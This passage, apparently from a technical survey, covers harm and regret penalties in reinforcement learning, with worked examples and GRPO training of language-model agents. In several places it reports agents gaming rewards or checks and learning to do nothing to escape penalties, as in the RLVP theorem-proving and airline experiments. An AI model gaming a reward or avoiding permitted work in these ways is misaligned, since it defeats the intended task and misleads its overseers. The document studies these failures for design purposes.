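Ordinary logs are harder to use than trials because drivers choose their own actions. If drivers swerve on wet roads and brake on dry ones, and the log omits the road conditions, both actions appear to avoid contact 90% of the time. The possible harm rate of swerving then appears to be 0% to 10%, when it is really 20% to 30%. Statisticians call this hidden confounding, which means that something missing from the records influences both the action and the result. It also distorts expected regret, because the averages are wrong. Assigning actions at random prevents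 it, but an analyst can't rule it out from the log alone.

### Assuming a link between the two outcomes

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, show how much is missing. The two-by-two table has four unknown proportions, and the data supply three equations. The correlation between the two outcomes supplies the fourth. If braking avoids contact with probability p and swerving does so with probability q, then:

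harm rate = p(1 − q) − ρ × √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

For the trial, this is about 0.18 − 0.224ρ, where the correlation ρ can range from about −0.53 to 0.80. Wu and colleagues argue that experts can often give a rough range for ρ, or at least its sign. In medicine, they expect ρ to be positive because a patient's general health affects the result of either treatment.

Assuming a positive correlation would be wrong here, because it would limit the harm rate to at most 18%, while the table by road conditions shows a rate of at least 20%. The correlation is negative because the conditions that make braking fail also tend to leave the next lane empty.

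*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi) uses an assumed correlation to train a policy for sequences of decisions with numerical outcomes, where higher is better. The paper illustrates the aim with four patients who receive either surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the best total outcome, 30, but is worse than medication in half of the decisions. Surgery at only the first stage gives a total of 29 and halves the harm rate to a quarter.

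Besides the harm rate, they define a harm value, which is counterfactual harm applied to one decision.

Their method assumes that there is no hidden confounding. It uses the records to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the outcome for each action in each state. It then needs a copula, which is a function that joins two separate distributions into a joint one. The designer chooses the copula and its correlation, since the records don't determine them. If the outcomes are normally distributed and the designer picks a normal copula, the difference between the outcomes is also normal, and:

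harm rate = Φ((r₀ − r₁) / s)

s = √(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀)

Here r₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for the action, r₀ and σ₀ are those for the reference action, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Suppose an action has a mean outcome of 6, the reference action has a mean outcome of 5, and both have a standard deviation of 2. If the two outcomes are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of their difference, s, is 2.83 and the harm rate is Φ(−0.35), or 36%. If their correlation is 0.9, s is 0.89 and the harm rate is Φ(−1.12), or 13%.

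The program then replaces each recorded outcome with:

adjusted outcome = recorded outcome − weight × harm rate

With a weight of 5, the penalty in the example is 1.81 at a correlation of 0 and 0.66 at 0.9. The action's advantage before the penalty is 1, so the agent rejects the action if we assume a correlation of 0 and prefers it if we assume 0.9, even though the records are the same.

Training uses fitted Q-iteration, a standard method for learning from a fixed set of records. It starts with rough estimates of all action values. For each record, it adds the adjusted outcome to the discounted value of the best action in the next state, then fits a model to predict these sums. It repeats this step with the new predictions.

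### What the method can and cannot detect

The harm rate compares only the immediate outcomes of a decision. When a vehicle fails to brake 50 metres from an obstacle, nothing bad happens at that step, so the harm rate is zero. By the time the vehicle hits the obstacle, braking can no longer prevent the collision. The method would therefore never penalise the mistake unless the designer redefined the outcome to include violations over the next several seconds.

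The comparator is also fixed. The designer names one reference action, or in an extension one reference policy, and the method measures how often the agent does worse than that. Like any comparison with a default policy, it doesn't test whether a better action existed.

Li and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best policy for the adjusted outcomes. The limit depends on the accuracy of the harm estimates, the number of records and how well they cover the available actions, and the number of rounds of fitting. It loosens as the agent looks further ahead. A related limit applies to excess harm, which is the harm the agent does beyond that of the best policy, which may itself do some harm. This limit also depends on how often the two best actions are nearly tied, because small errors can then change the agent's choice.

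Both results assume that the estimated harm rate approaches the true one as the data grow, which happens only if the designer assumes the right correlation. If the true correlation in the worked example is 0.9 and the designer assumes 0, the estimate stays near 36% instead of approaching 13%, however many records there are.

The simulations avoid this difficulty because the method assumed a correlation of 1, which matches their outcome formula: it adds the same random noise whichever action the agent takes. In the simpler simulation, a weight of 0.1 cut average harm from 0.126 to 0.070 and reduced the discounted outcome only from 2.304 to 2.264. A weight of 0.5 cut harm further, to 0.043, but lowered the outcome to 1.712. A penalty based on harm can also be too large, since raising the weight to 0.9 left harm at 0.043 but lowered the outcome to 0.981, well below the 1.548 of a policy that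 chose at random.

### The HIV study

Li and colleagues also applied the method to data on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, measured monthly for 60 months. They grouped the drug combinations into four treatments and used one as the reference action. The table gives the estimated harm rate at each assumed correlation. A weight of zero means training ignored harm.

| Weight | Outcome at correlation 0 | Harm at correlation 0 | Harm at correlation 0.5 | Harm at correlation 1 |
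|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.063 | 0.268 | 0.268 | 0.268 |
| 3 | 5.324 | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.130 |
| 5 | 5.112 | 0.081 | 0.109 | 0.113 |
| 7 | 5.095 | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.077 |

At a correlation of 0, weights of 3, 5 and 7 reduced estimated harm by 54%, 70% and 76%, and reduced the outcome by 12%, 16% and 16%. The treatment choices in the original data had an outcome of only 3.345 and a harm rate of 0.383.

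Li and colleagues summarise the result as a reduction in harm of about 70% for weights above 3, with a comparable outcome. Across the three correlations, the reductions at weights 5 and 7 range from 58% to 76% and average 68%. So 70% is a fair average, but the reductions vary widely, and "comparable" seems generous for an outcome that is up to 19% lower.

For a weight of zero, the paper gives a harm rate of 0.268 under all three assumed correlations, without explaining why. The policy doesn't depend on the correlation, but the estimate of its harm should, because the correlation appears in the formula. If 0.268 was calculated using only one correlation, the reductions reported for the other two compare harm rates estimated under different correlations.

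Nobody observed these harm rates directly. The training penalty and the final score came from the same kind of formula, so an error in the assumed link would affect both. The evaluation also reweights individual monthly decisions from the original data, so it tests the new policy mostly in the states that the old treatments led to, which may differ from those the new policy would reach.

### Limiting harm without choosing a correlation

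A designer can instead guard against the worst correlation that fits the data. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) does this for a single decision with two options and a yes-or-no outcome. For each new case, the method tests the hypothesis that the new action would turn out worse than the default, and takes the new action only if the evidence against it is strong enough. If the designer sets a limit of 5%, the probability that the method takes the new action and does harm is at most 5%.

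With data from a randomised trial, this guarantee holds for any sample size, even if the model that predicts outcomes is wrong. With ordinary records, it holds approximately in large samples if the designer has a good model of either the outcomes or the past decisions, but it can still fail if there is hidden confounding.

This guarantee makes the method cautious. In the braking trial, when the road conditions are unknown, swerving might harm as many as 30% of vehicles, so a policy with a 5% limit could swerve on only a sixth of trips, even if swerving never did any harm. When the designer knows the road conditions, the highest possible harm rate on wet roads is 10%. The policy can then swerve on every wet trip, which is half of all trips, and stay within the limit.

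### Changing only the decisions that matter

Expected regret can also decide when to overrule an existing policy. Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, start with a baseline policy that its users would rather not change, such as an approved clinical routine. They give each case a score:

score = baseline's violation risk − lowest achievable violation risk

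The program keeps the baseline's decision if the score is below a threshold and otherwise switches to the safest action. Joshi and colleagues prove that, with the right threshold, this keeps as many of the baseline's decisions as possible for a given limit on overall violation risk.

Subtracting the lowest achievable risk matters when some violations are unavoidable. Suppose that on 10% of trips the baseline has a 50% risk of contact that no action can reduce. On another 10%, it has a 30% risk that the safest action would remove, and the remaining trips carry no risk. The overall risk is 8%. Switching from the baseline to the safest action makes no difference on the first group of trips, but on the second it reduces the overall risk to 5%. No policy can go lower, so a limit of 4% would be impossible to meet, as in the example of the runaway multiplier.

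The designer fits a model of the risks, then uses separate calibration data to pick the threshold. For each candidate threshold, the program counts the violations in n calibration cases, adds one as a precaution, and divides by n + 1. It keeps the highest threshold whose result is within the limit.

If some fallback action never causes a violation, this procedure keeps the expected risk within the limit. The proof requires only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Without such a fallback, and under further conditions, the risk can exceed the limit by up to a constant times log(n)/n, where n is the number of calibration cases. The constant in the proof is at least 48, so with 5,000 calibration cases the allowance is 0.08 or more, which is large compared with a limit of 0.1.

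The experiments came much closer to the limit. In one, a program used chest X-rays to choose between no action, antibiotics, quarantine and further tests. With a limit of 10% and no perfectly safe fallback, the method cut the violation risk from 18% to 10% by changing 9% of decisions. Switching at random needed to change 22% to reach the same risk. In another experiment, the method sent difficult questions from a small language model to a larger, slower one. It met three limits on the error rate with 12% to 19% less computation than random switching. The real saving is smaller, because the formula for computation counts only the model that answers, while the score also uses the larger model's internal response to the question.

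Random switching is an easy method to beat. Joshi and colleagues do not compare their score with the baseline's risk alone. That comparison would test whether subtracting the lowest achievable risk helps.

The data from the X-ray and language-model tasks are also more informative than a driving log. In the X-ray task, the true diagnosis determines the loss from every possible action, and in the language-model task, both models answered every question. A designer with only a log would have to estimate the risk of actions nobody took, and hidden confounding could bias those estimates. The method handles only single decisions, so a designer would have to extend it to cover mistakes whose consequences come later.

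### Checking the assumptions

Since the records can't confirm the correlation or rule out hidden confounding, the designer can test how much the conclusions depend on them:

1. Group the records by situation and count how often each action appears in each group.
2. Estimate the average result of each action in each group. If the penalty uses expected regret, go to step 5.
3. Calculate the lowest and highest harm rates that fit these estimates.
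4. Find the correlation at which the preferred action changes, and judge whether the real one could be on the other side.
5. Shift the estimated averages to find out how much hidden confounding it would take to change the preferred action.

In the example with mean outcomes of 6 and 5 and a weight of 5, the preferred action changes at a correlation of about 0.82, so the designer only needs to know whether the correlation is above or below that figure. Even at 0.9, the case for the preferred action is fragile, because the preference reverses if hidden confounding has inflated that action's average outcome by 0.15.

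*Bounding the Probabilities of Benefit and Harm Through Sensitivity Parameters and Proxies* (2023) gives limits on harm that depend on how strong the analyst thinks hidden confounding could be. For sequences of decisions, *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the worst case over every environment behaviour consistent with the records.

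Step 1 often produces groups with almost no data on the alternative. If a log contains four swerves on icy roads and all four avoided contact, the true failure rate could still be as high as 53% at the usual 95% confidence level. Reducing that figure to 5% would take 59 swerves without a contact. If nobody ever swerved on ice, we can't tell from the log whether swerving would have prevented any of the contacts there.

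The safest remedy is to collect the missing data, in a small trial if the risk is acceptable and otherwise in a simulator. Until then, the designer could use an unconditional penalty for those groups, since it requires only the violation cost of the action taken. This penalty still ranks the actions within a group as a proportional charge would, but it also counts unavoidable violations against the agent. The agent therefore learns to avoid situations with few records, which may be sensible on an icy road that nobody has tested but would be a mistake on a safe road that rarely appears in the log.

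## Comparing repeated attempts by language-model agents

A log rarely shows what a different action would have done, but the usual training for language-model agents produces some of that information. In these agents, a language model chooses actions such as running commands or calling a company's software. A common training method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the agent try the same task several times, scores each attempt and subtracts the group's average score to get the attempt's advantage. The standard version also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training then makes an attempt's actions more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

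The other attempts serve as the baseline, so GRPO doesn't need a critic. But if every attempt gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such tasks zero-variance prompts.

### Penalties that cancel

Write R for an attempt's reward and c for its violation cost. With an unconditional penalty of weight λ and no division by the standard deviation:

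advantage = (R − average R) − λ (c − average c)

If the same unavoidable violation adds u to the cost of every attempt, it also adds u to the average, and the two cancel.

Suppose an agent has to correct a customer's record. Opening the record copies personal data into an unsecured log, which adds 1 to the violation cost of every attempt. Some attempts also skip a required backup, which adds another 1. Completing the task gives a reward of 1, and the penalty weight is 0.5.

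| Attempt | Reward | Violation cost | Advantage, unconditional penalty | Advantage, penalty on excess only | Advantage, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: completes, makes backup | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| B: completes, skips backup | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C: fails, makes backup | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| D: fails, skips backup | 0 | 2 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −1 |

Waiving the unavoidable 1 leaves every advantage unchanged, so the unconditional penalty and the penalty on excess train the agent identically. The equivalence result for proportional charges concerned the best policy, but here even the individual updates are the same. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) derive the same cancellation in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, showing that if every attempt in a group exceeds its budget, a fixed penalty for doing so has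 no effect, however large.

The cancellation works only if the violation affects every attempt equally. If a server fails at random in half of all attempts and forces the agent to miss a deadline, all eight attempts in a group have the failure only 0.4% of the time. In nearly every other group, the attempts with the failure score worse than those without it, and the cleanest attempt makes the missed deadline look avoidable. A designer who controls the test environment can prevent this by giving every attempt in a group the same server failures.

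Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different problem. *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) penalises models that work with images for each extra look at an image. It proves that if every attempt in a group is correct and they differ only in the number of unverified looks, the division cancels the size of the penalty per look out of the formula. By the same argument, if attempts differ only in their violation penalty, weighting that penalty by 0.01 has exactly the same effect as weighting it by 100. The paper instead subtracts the average from the penalty without dividing, and handles the task reward separately.

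### What a gate on the cleanest attempt adds

The last column of the table uses the cleanest attempt as the comparator. An attempt that violates more than the cleanest one is penalised for all its violations, and the others receive no penalty. Making the backup is now worth 1 instead of 0.5, because attempts that skip it are also penalised for the unavoidable log entry.

In general, this gate widens the gap between the cleanest attempts and the rest by λ times the cleanest attempt's violation cost. If that cost is zero, the gate has no effect.

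Excusing a yes-or-no violation as unavoidable when no attempt in the group avoided it never changes the advantages in GRPO. If some attempt avoided the violation, the penalties are the same with or without this rule. If none did, every attempt receives the same penalty, which cancels when the group's mean reward is subtracted.

Unavoidable violations can make an adjustable λ keep rising, which can affect other groups even though the penalty cancels in the groups that caused the rise. As with regret, applying the limit to each attempt's violations beyond those of the cleanest attempt in its group would prevent this rise.

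### Whether the comparator must have completed the task

The attempt with the lowest violation cost is often one in which the agent does nothing. Suppose the penalty weight in the example is 1.5, and in one attempt the agent declines to open the record, so it gets no reward and no violation cost. That attempt scores 0, while attempt A scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Gating the penalty on the lowest violation cost among the attempts doesn't help, because that cost is zero.

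If the comparator must have completed the task, the cleanest successful attempt has a cost of 1. Attempt A then scores 1, declining scores 0, and attempt B scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the agent learns to do the job and make the backup. This has the same drawback as leaving refusal out of the comparison in the delivery example. If the only way to complete a task is to delete a customer's data, the agent is not penalised for the deletion. Requiring completion suits violations that the designer would accept to get the job done, but an absolute prohibition needs an ungated penalty.

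Researchers who train models to give shorter answers have faced a similar choice. *ShorterBetter* (2025) compares each answer's length with that of the shortest correct answer in the group, or with the average length if none is correct. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) favours comparing lengths only among correct answers. It warns that the rule used for Kimi-k1.5 could encourage models to game the reward, because it also rewards short wrong answers.

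A successful attempt can set too high a standard for the others if it succeeded by luck. *SmartThinker* (2026) uses a longer target length than *ShorterBetter* and reports that this milder compression preserves the quality of the model's reasoning. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) applies its length penalty only to problems where the share of correct answers reaches a threshold. A designer could similarly require several successful attempts without violations before treating a violation as avoidable.

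The designer also needs a rule for groups in which no attempt succeeds. *When Should a VLM Look?* removes the penalty in those groups, which seems reasonable for extra looks at an image but dangerous for violations. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 43% of groups of eight contain no success, and the agent could delete files in those groups without being penalised.

### Safe routes that the agent never tries

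The main error in this kind of comparison is treating a safe route as unavailable because no attempt found it. If each attempt has a 5% chance of finding the route, the chance that all n attempts miss it is 0.95^n, which is 66% for 8 attempts, 44% for 16 and 4% for 64.

The unconditional penalty has the same problem for a yes-or-no violation, because it cancels out when every attempt in a group commits the violation. Requiring the comparator to have completed the task makes the error more common. If half of the attempts that find the safe route also complete the task, 82% of groups of 8 and 20% of groups of 64 have no suitable comparator.

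Training can also make the safe route rarer. When no attempt in a group finds it, unsafe attempts that complete the task still score higher than attempts that fail, so the agent learns to take the unsafe route more often. If the probability of finding the safe route falls to 0.01, no attempt finds it in 92% of groups of 8 attempts and 53% of groups of 64.

Larger groups help, but 64 attempts take about eight times as much computation as 8. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) argues against giving every task the same number of attempts. In its illustration, the model solves one problem on the second attempt and a harder one only on the tenth. A designer could likewise continue sampling only for tasks where every attempt so far has violated the constraint.

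Comparing attempts cannot teach an agent the safe route if it never tries that route, however many attempts it makes. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes a task in which an agent must read an access-control file and request access before writing to a protected file. If it skips either step, the system reports success but writes nothing. The starting model never read the access-control file, even when its instructions included the rule. Every method that relied on rewards alone ended with no successes. After Li and Shi added one demonstration, the agent succeeded on every held-out test.

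A demonstration can also serve as the comparator. Ye, Yao and colleagues (*CARE-PO*, 2026) train agents to make fewer tool calls, such as web searches. They criticise methods that take the comparator from the agent's own attempts, because the standard then moves as the agent changes. With violations, an agent that became more reckless would produce less demanding comparators. Before training starts, Ye and colleagues estimate how many calls each task needs, and they add a recorded successful attempt to every group. If the recorded attempt's advantage is negative, the program replaces it with zero, so the attempt can pull the agent towards it but never push the agent away.

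At 27 billion parameters, the comparison method drifted towards making no tool calls, while CARE-PO kept making them at all three sizes tested. CARE-PO differs from the comparison method in several ways, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the recorded attempt. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) replaces attempts with correct solutions only when all eight attempts fail, and replaces at most four, so that the group contains both successes and failures.

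A demonstration proves only that a violation was avoidable in the circumstances in which the demonstration was recorded. If the manager who approves access was available that day but is away now, the agent may not be able to follow the same route. A rule check can cover this case. A program checks whether the manager was available during the agent's attempt and signals to the gate whether a compliant route existed, regardless of what the agent tried.

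### RLVP's penalties for breaking rules

Li and Shi also use rule checks, but to detect violations. They designed RLVP for agents that make phone calls and resolve disputes on people's behalf. Such an agent may get the right result in an unacceptable way. At each step, a program compares the current state and the agent's action with written rules. If the action breaks a rule, such as one against destructive commands, the program penalises the text that produced the action. The agent earns a credit for taking a required step, such as checking a precondition. The program normalises these step signals separately from the task reward, then combines the two.

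Rules trigger this penalty regardless of regret, and the program never checks whether the agent could have complied. RLVP's results therefore support placing an unconditional penalty precisely, but they provide no direct evidence about excusing unavoidable violations.

The penalty is particularly useful when every attempt in a group fails or every attempt succeeds. The task reward then cancels out when the attempts are compared, but the penalty can still distinguish the attempts that broke a rule from those that didn't.

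Li and Shi first tested this on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. The rules required agents to check preconditions before acting, to read something before changing it, and not to repeat a request that had just been refused. Agents trained only on the task reward completed the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every episode. With RLVP, close to 100% of episodes were free of violations and the success rate stayed high. The text reports five training runs with a 4-billion-parameter model and similar results for models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, but the heading of the results chart lists three runs.

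They then used TerminalBench, where agents run real commands in isolated containers. The rules covered destructive actions such as deleting files or dropping a database. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, five times with each method.

| Result on TerminalBench | RLVP | Task reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 9.7% ± 6.0 | 12.2% ± 7.6 |
| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
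| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

The drop in violations is large compared with the variation between runs, and the agent didn't achieve it by doing less. It is less clear that performance didn't suffer. The standard error of the difference in success is about 4 percentage points, so five runs can't rule out a substantial loss. Li and Shi acknowledge that success was close to the lowest possible level and that the test needs repeating with a more capable model.

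They draw four design rules from their experiments:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress.
2. Keep the task reward as the agent's main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action.
4. Make sure the agent can reach the compliant action early in training and can't game the check.

Li and Shi tested the parts of the method by comparing versions with and without them, again with five runs each. Without the credits and demonstrations, the penalty didn't reliably produce agents that were both compliant and successful. Removing the credits made learning slower and less stable. Only the full version consistently combined high success with almost no violations. That version also includes a few scripted demonstrations and gradually withdraws the step signals once the agent complies.

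One experiment behind the fourth rule suggests that it is risky to use a learned estimate to decide when a penalty applies. Li and Shi replaced the rules with the model's own judgement of whether it had broken them, using a model with 1.7 billion parameters and three runs. The judge caught every violation, and only about 6% of the violations it reported were false. But agents trained on its verdicts averaged 0.94 violations per episode and never completed the task, while agents trained with the exact rules averaged 0.38 violations and a success rate of 0.33. The spread of 0.47 around that success rate suggests that one run succeeded and two failed, which makes the comparison weaker than the averages imply. Still, Li and Shi attribute the judge's failure to its false positives, which a learned estimate of avoidability would also produce.

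### Learning to do nothing

Li and Shi's second design rule comes from a test in which they removed the task reward. They trained a model with 30 billion parameters to prove theorems and penalised each proof step that produced an error. Success fell to about zero in all three runs. An agent that attempts nothing makes no errors, so it gets the highest possible score. Within a group, an inactive attempt scores above average whenever another attempt makes a mistake, so training makes inactivity more likely.

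Three other versions rewarded some form of progress without a penalty, and they kept working in every run. When Li and Shi combined the penalty with a credit for progress, training collapsed in two runs and reached a 100% success rate in the third. They consider the overall pattern reliable but not the exact figures.

Adding a task reward doesn't always prevent the collapse. In simulated airline customer service, general rules such as confirming before making a change led the agent to stop making risky calls altogether, even though it still received the task reward. Rules taken from the airline's own procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, did not have this effect when Li and Shi withdrew the step signals early. But on average these rules did no better than the task reward alone.

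Gating the penalty on the attempt with the fewest violations wouldn't solve the problem, because the inactive attempt has the fewest and makes every error look avoidable. If the comparison attempt must have completed the task, groups with no successful attempt receive no penalty. Those groups then give the agent no incentive to stop acting, but it also learns nothing from them about avoiding violations. Li and Shi didn't test either kind of gate.

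### Agents with varying budgets

Lamb and colleagues compare ways of penalising agents that exceed a budget. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps, and on BabyAI, a simple grid world. At every turn, the agent sees its total and remaining budget, measured in steps, tool calls or generated tokens (words and word fragments). Training groups eight attempts at the same task with the same budget and subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, without dividing by the standard deviation.

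Four of Lamb and colleagues' reward schemes illustrate the main differences. The first, which they call Gate, gives no reward to an attempt that overspends, but it doesn't account for alternatives. The second gives such an attempt −1. The third, Rate, subtracts a learned penalty that rises when agents overspend too often at that budget. The fourth, Dual, combines a learned penalty with a penalty for the size of the overspend.

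Suppose the budget is 10 steps, every attempt overspends, and the learned price is 0.5:

| Attempt | No reward | Fixed −1 | Learned price | Learned price and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes in 12 steps | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Completes in 18 steps | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Fails after 12 steps | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

With no reward or a fixed −1, all three attempts score the same and the agent learns nothing. With the learned price, the shared 0.5 cancels, so the agent still learns to complete the task. In effect, this scheme doesn't penalise overspending common to all attempts. Adding the size penalty also teaches the agent to overspend by less, much as methods for infeasible states are designed to limit harm they can't prevent.

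When some attempts stay within budget, the fixed −1 ranks a failure within budget above a success over budget, while withholding the reward ranks them equally. Lamb and colleagues limit the learned penalties so that a success over budget never scores below a failure within budget.

The experiments measured how often each agent completed its task within budget, and how far it fell short of the best method at each budget. The average shortfall was 2.9 percentage points for the learned price with the size penalty, 3.3 for no reward, 6.0 for the fixed −1 and 7.5 for the learned price alone. The fixed −1 generally kept the highest share of attempts within budget, whether or not they succeeded. The poor result for the learned price alone shows that excusing shared overspending isn't enough, because if every attempt overspends and fails, the price cancels out and nothing else distinguishes the attempts.

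Most of these comparisons rest on a single training run. When Lamb and colleagues ran one of their other schemes three times, the results differed by around 10 points at intermediate budgets, so the order of the leading methods could easily change.

The learned penalty weight also has a version of the runaway-multiplier problem, because all tasks with the same step budget share one weight. If some tasks with a 10-step budget can't be done in 10 steps, their overruns keep raising the weight for the tasks that can, until it reaches the maximum.

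Some methods remove violating attempts from the comparison. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) leaves out attempts that run over budget, because attempts that use tools tend to be longer and penalising overlong attempts would discourage tool use. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) proposes comparing only compliant attempts on usefulness and treating the others as evidence of violations. This leaves nothing to compare if no attempt complies. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) instead adjusts the reward for an answer's length only when longer or shorter answers are clearly more accurate within the group of attempts.

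None of these methods waives the penalty for a rule violation specifically because no compliant attempt exists. Subtracting the group average already cancels any penalty that all attempts share, which may explain why there has been little demand for a separate rule for this case.

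## Setting a ceiling on the penalty

Lamb and colleagues set a ceiling on the penalty for a violation by requiring that a success over budget never score below a failure within budget. Without a ceiling, the penalty can outweigh the reward for the task and make doing nothing the best policy. Li and Shi's theorem-proving agents gave up in this way when they were trained only on penalties.

A ceiling also limits the damage from mistakes. Suppose a learned safety value wrongly predicts a violation cost of 30 on one trip in a batch of 100. At a penalty weight of 10, that trip loses 300, while about half of the other trips earn 1 and the rest earn 3. Many algorithms divide every advantage by the standard deviation of the batch, which is about 1 without the mistake and about 30 with it. The mistake therefore shrinks the gap between the trips that earn 1 and those that earn 3 to a thirtieth of its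 size, and the agent learns almost nothing about the task from that batch. With a penalty ceiling of 5, the standard deviation stays close to 1.

A ceiling makes the penalty less accurate. If a contact does harm worth 10, the penalty for a fast trip should average 5. Suppose a ceiling limits the penalty to 2.5, and a customer pays 4 for a fast trip and 1 for a slow one. The vehicle will drive fast because the extra 3 it earns exceeds the penalty, even though the expected harm is worth 5.

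### What the limit applies to

Write K for the ceiling and x for the violation cost or regret that the designer penalises.

| What the designer limits | Penalty | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each violation | min(λx, K) | Rare violations need a very high ceiling |
| Each decision | min(λ × regret, K) | Many decisions can still add up to a large total |
| The whole episode | min(sum of λx, K) | Further violations are free once the total reaches K |
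| The penalty weight | λx, with λ at most λ_max | The penalty has no limit unless x has one |
| A fraction f of the task reward R | min(λx, fR) | An attempt that earns nothing can violate for free |
| Smooth saturation | K × (1 − exp(−λx / K)) | The penalty is too low well before it reaches K |

The smooth version is close to λx when x is small and levels off towards K as x grows. When λx equals K, the penalty is only 63% of K. If the limit applies to the whole episode, the same action is penalised early on but not after the limit is reached, so the agent has to observe its running total to predict its penalties.

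### Deterring violations without stopping work

Let G be the extra reward the agent gets by violating, and R the reward it gets for doing the task that way. A penalty that deters the violation and still leaves the agent a reason to work satisfies:

G < expected penalty < R

In the running example, fast driving earns 3, slow driving earns 1 and staying parked earns 0, so G is 2 and R is 3. If the charge for choosing to drive fast reaches its ceiling, the ceiling therefore has to lie between 2 and 3. With a ceiling of 2.5, slow driving scores 1, fast driving 0.5 and parking 0.

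The lower condition matters more for a fully trained agent. If the vehicle has already learned to drive slowly, a penalty of 50 for driving fast does no harm, because slow trips are not penalised. The upper condition matters earlier in training, when the vehicle may have tried only fast driving and parking. A penalty above 3 then teaches it to park, so it never discovers slow driving.

The numbers change if the designer limits the penalty for each contact, because only half of fast trips lead to contact. The ceiling must then be above 4 to deter fast driving and below 6 to keep fast driving better than parking. A ceiling equal to the task reward of 3, or to a fraction of it, is too low. Even at 3, a fast trip scores 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the vehicle still drives fast.

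If a decision leads to a violation with probability p, the ceiling on the penalty for each violation must lie between G/p and R/p. When one fast trip in 1,000 involves a contact, the ceiling must be between 2,000 and 3,000. At that rate, a penalty of 2,500 has a standard deviation of about 79 per trip, so the ceiling no longer protects the task signal. Penalising the decision to go fast instead avoids this, because that penalty stays between 2 and 3 however rare contact is, but the designer then needs a good estimate of the risk.

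Mistaken penalties narrow the range of workable penalties from both ends. Suppose every fast trip receives a penalty of K, and a fraction f of slow trips receive it by mistake. Slow driving beats fast driving if K(1 − f) is above 2, and it beats parking if fK is below 1. When 10% of slow trips are wrongly penalised, K can be anything from about 2.2 to 10. At 30%, the range is about 2.9 to 3.3. If a third or more are wrongly penalised, no ceiling works, and the designer has to improve the estimate of avoidability before setting one.

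### Beyond the ceiling

Once a penalty reaches its ceiling, a worse violation adds no further penalty. The delivery across the icy ramp is worth 3, and the uncapped penalties are 4 for braking and 10 for not braking, so the vehicle refuses the job. With a ceiling of 2.5, both penalties become 2.5. Braking then scores 0.5, while not braking scores 1.5 because it earns an extra 1, so the vehicle accepts the delivery and slides down the ramp without braking.

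Subtracting the unavoidable 0.4 before applying the ceiling solves this. The penalties are then 0 and 2.5, the scores are 3 and 1.5, and the vehicle brakes. Another solution is to keep increasing the penalty beyond the ceiling, but at a lower rate. At a fifth of the normal rate, the penalties are 2.8 and 4, so the vehicle brakes and the delivery is still worth doing. However, the penalty then has no absolute limit, so a large enough error in the estimate can still outweigh the task reward.

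A ceiling on the penalty for each violation also favours rare disasters over frequent scrapes. Suppose the ceiling is 5 and the vehicle has to choose between a certain scrape with a violation cost of 0.4 and a 10% chance of a crash with a cost of 10. The crash has the higher expected cost, 1 against 0.4. But the scrape's penalty is 4, while the crash's penalty is capped at 5 and so averages only 0.5, which leads the vehicle to risk the crash.

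With an episode limit, violations go unpenalised once the total penalty reaches the limit. If an episode contains ten trips and the limit is 2.5, ten fast trips score 27.5 and ten slow ones score 10. Raising the limit to 25 deters the vehicle from making fast trips at the start of the day. But if it makes five anyway, at a penalty of 5 each, it reaches the limit and has no reason to slow down for the other five. A separate limit for each trip avoids this.

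### Ranking violations above reward

If the penalty has a ceiling, a large enough reward can outweigh it. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, objects more broadly that if rewards have no upper limit, the agent may find one that outweighs any penalty. Alcaraz also rejects multiplying the reward by zero after a violation, because this would raise a negative reward to zero and leave a second violation unpenalised. Multiplying by a fraction between 0 and 1 brings back the first problem, because a large reward is still large after the reduction.

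His agent learns two values for each action, the expected number of violations and the expected reward. It keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward. This is called lexicographic ordering because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. The designer doesn't need to set a penalty weight or a ceiling. Even when every action leads to a violation, the agent picks one with the fewest expected violations, so it brakes on the icy ramp if the violation counts reflect severity.

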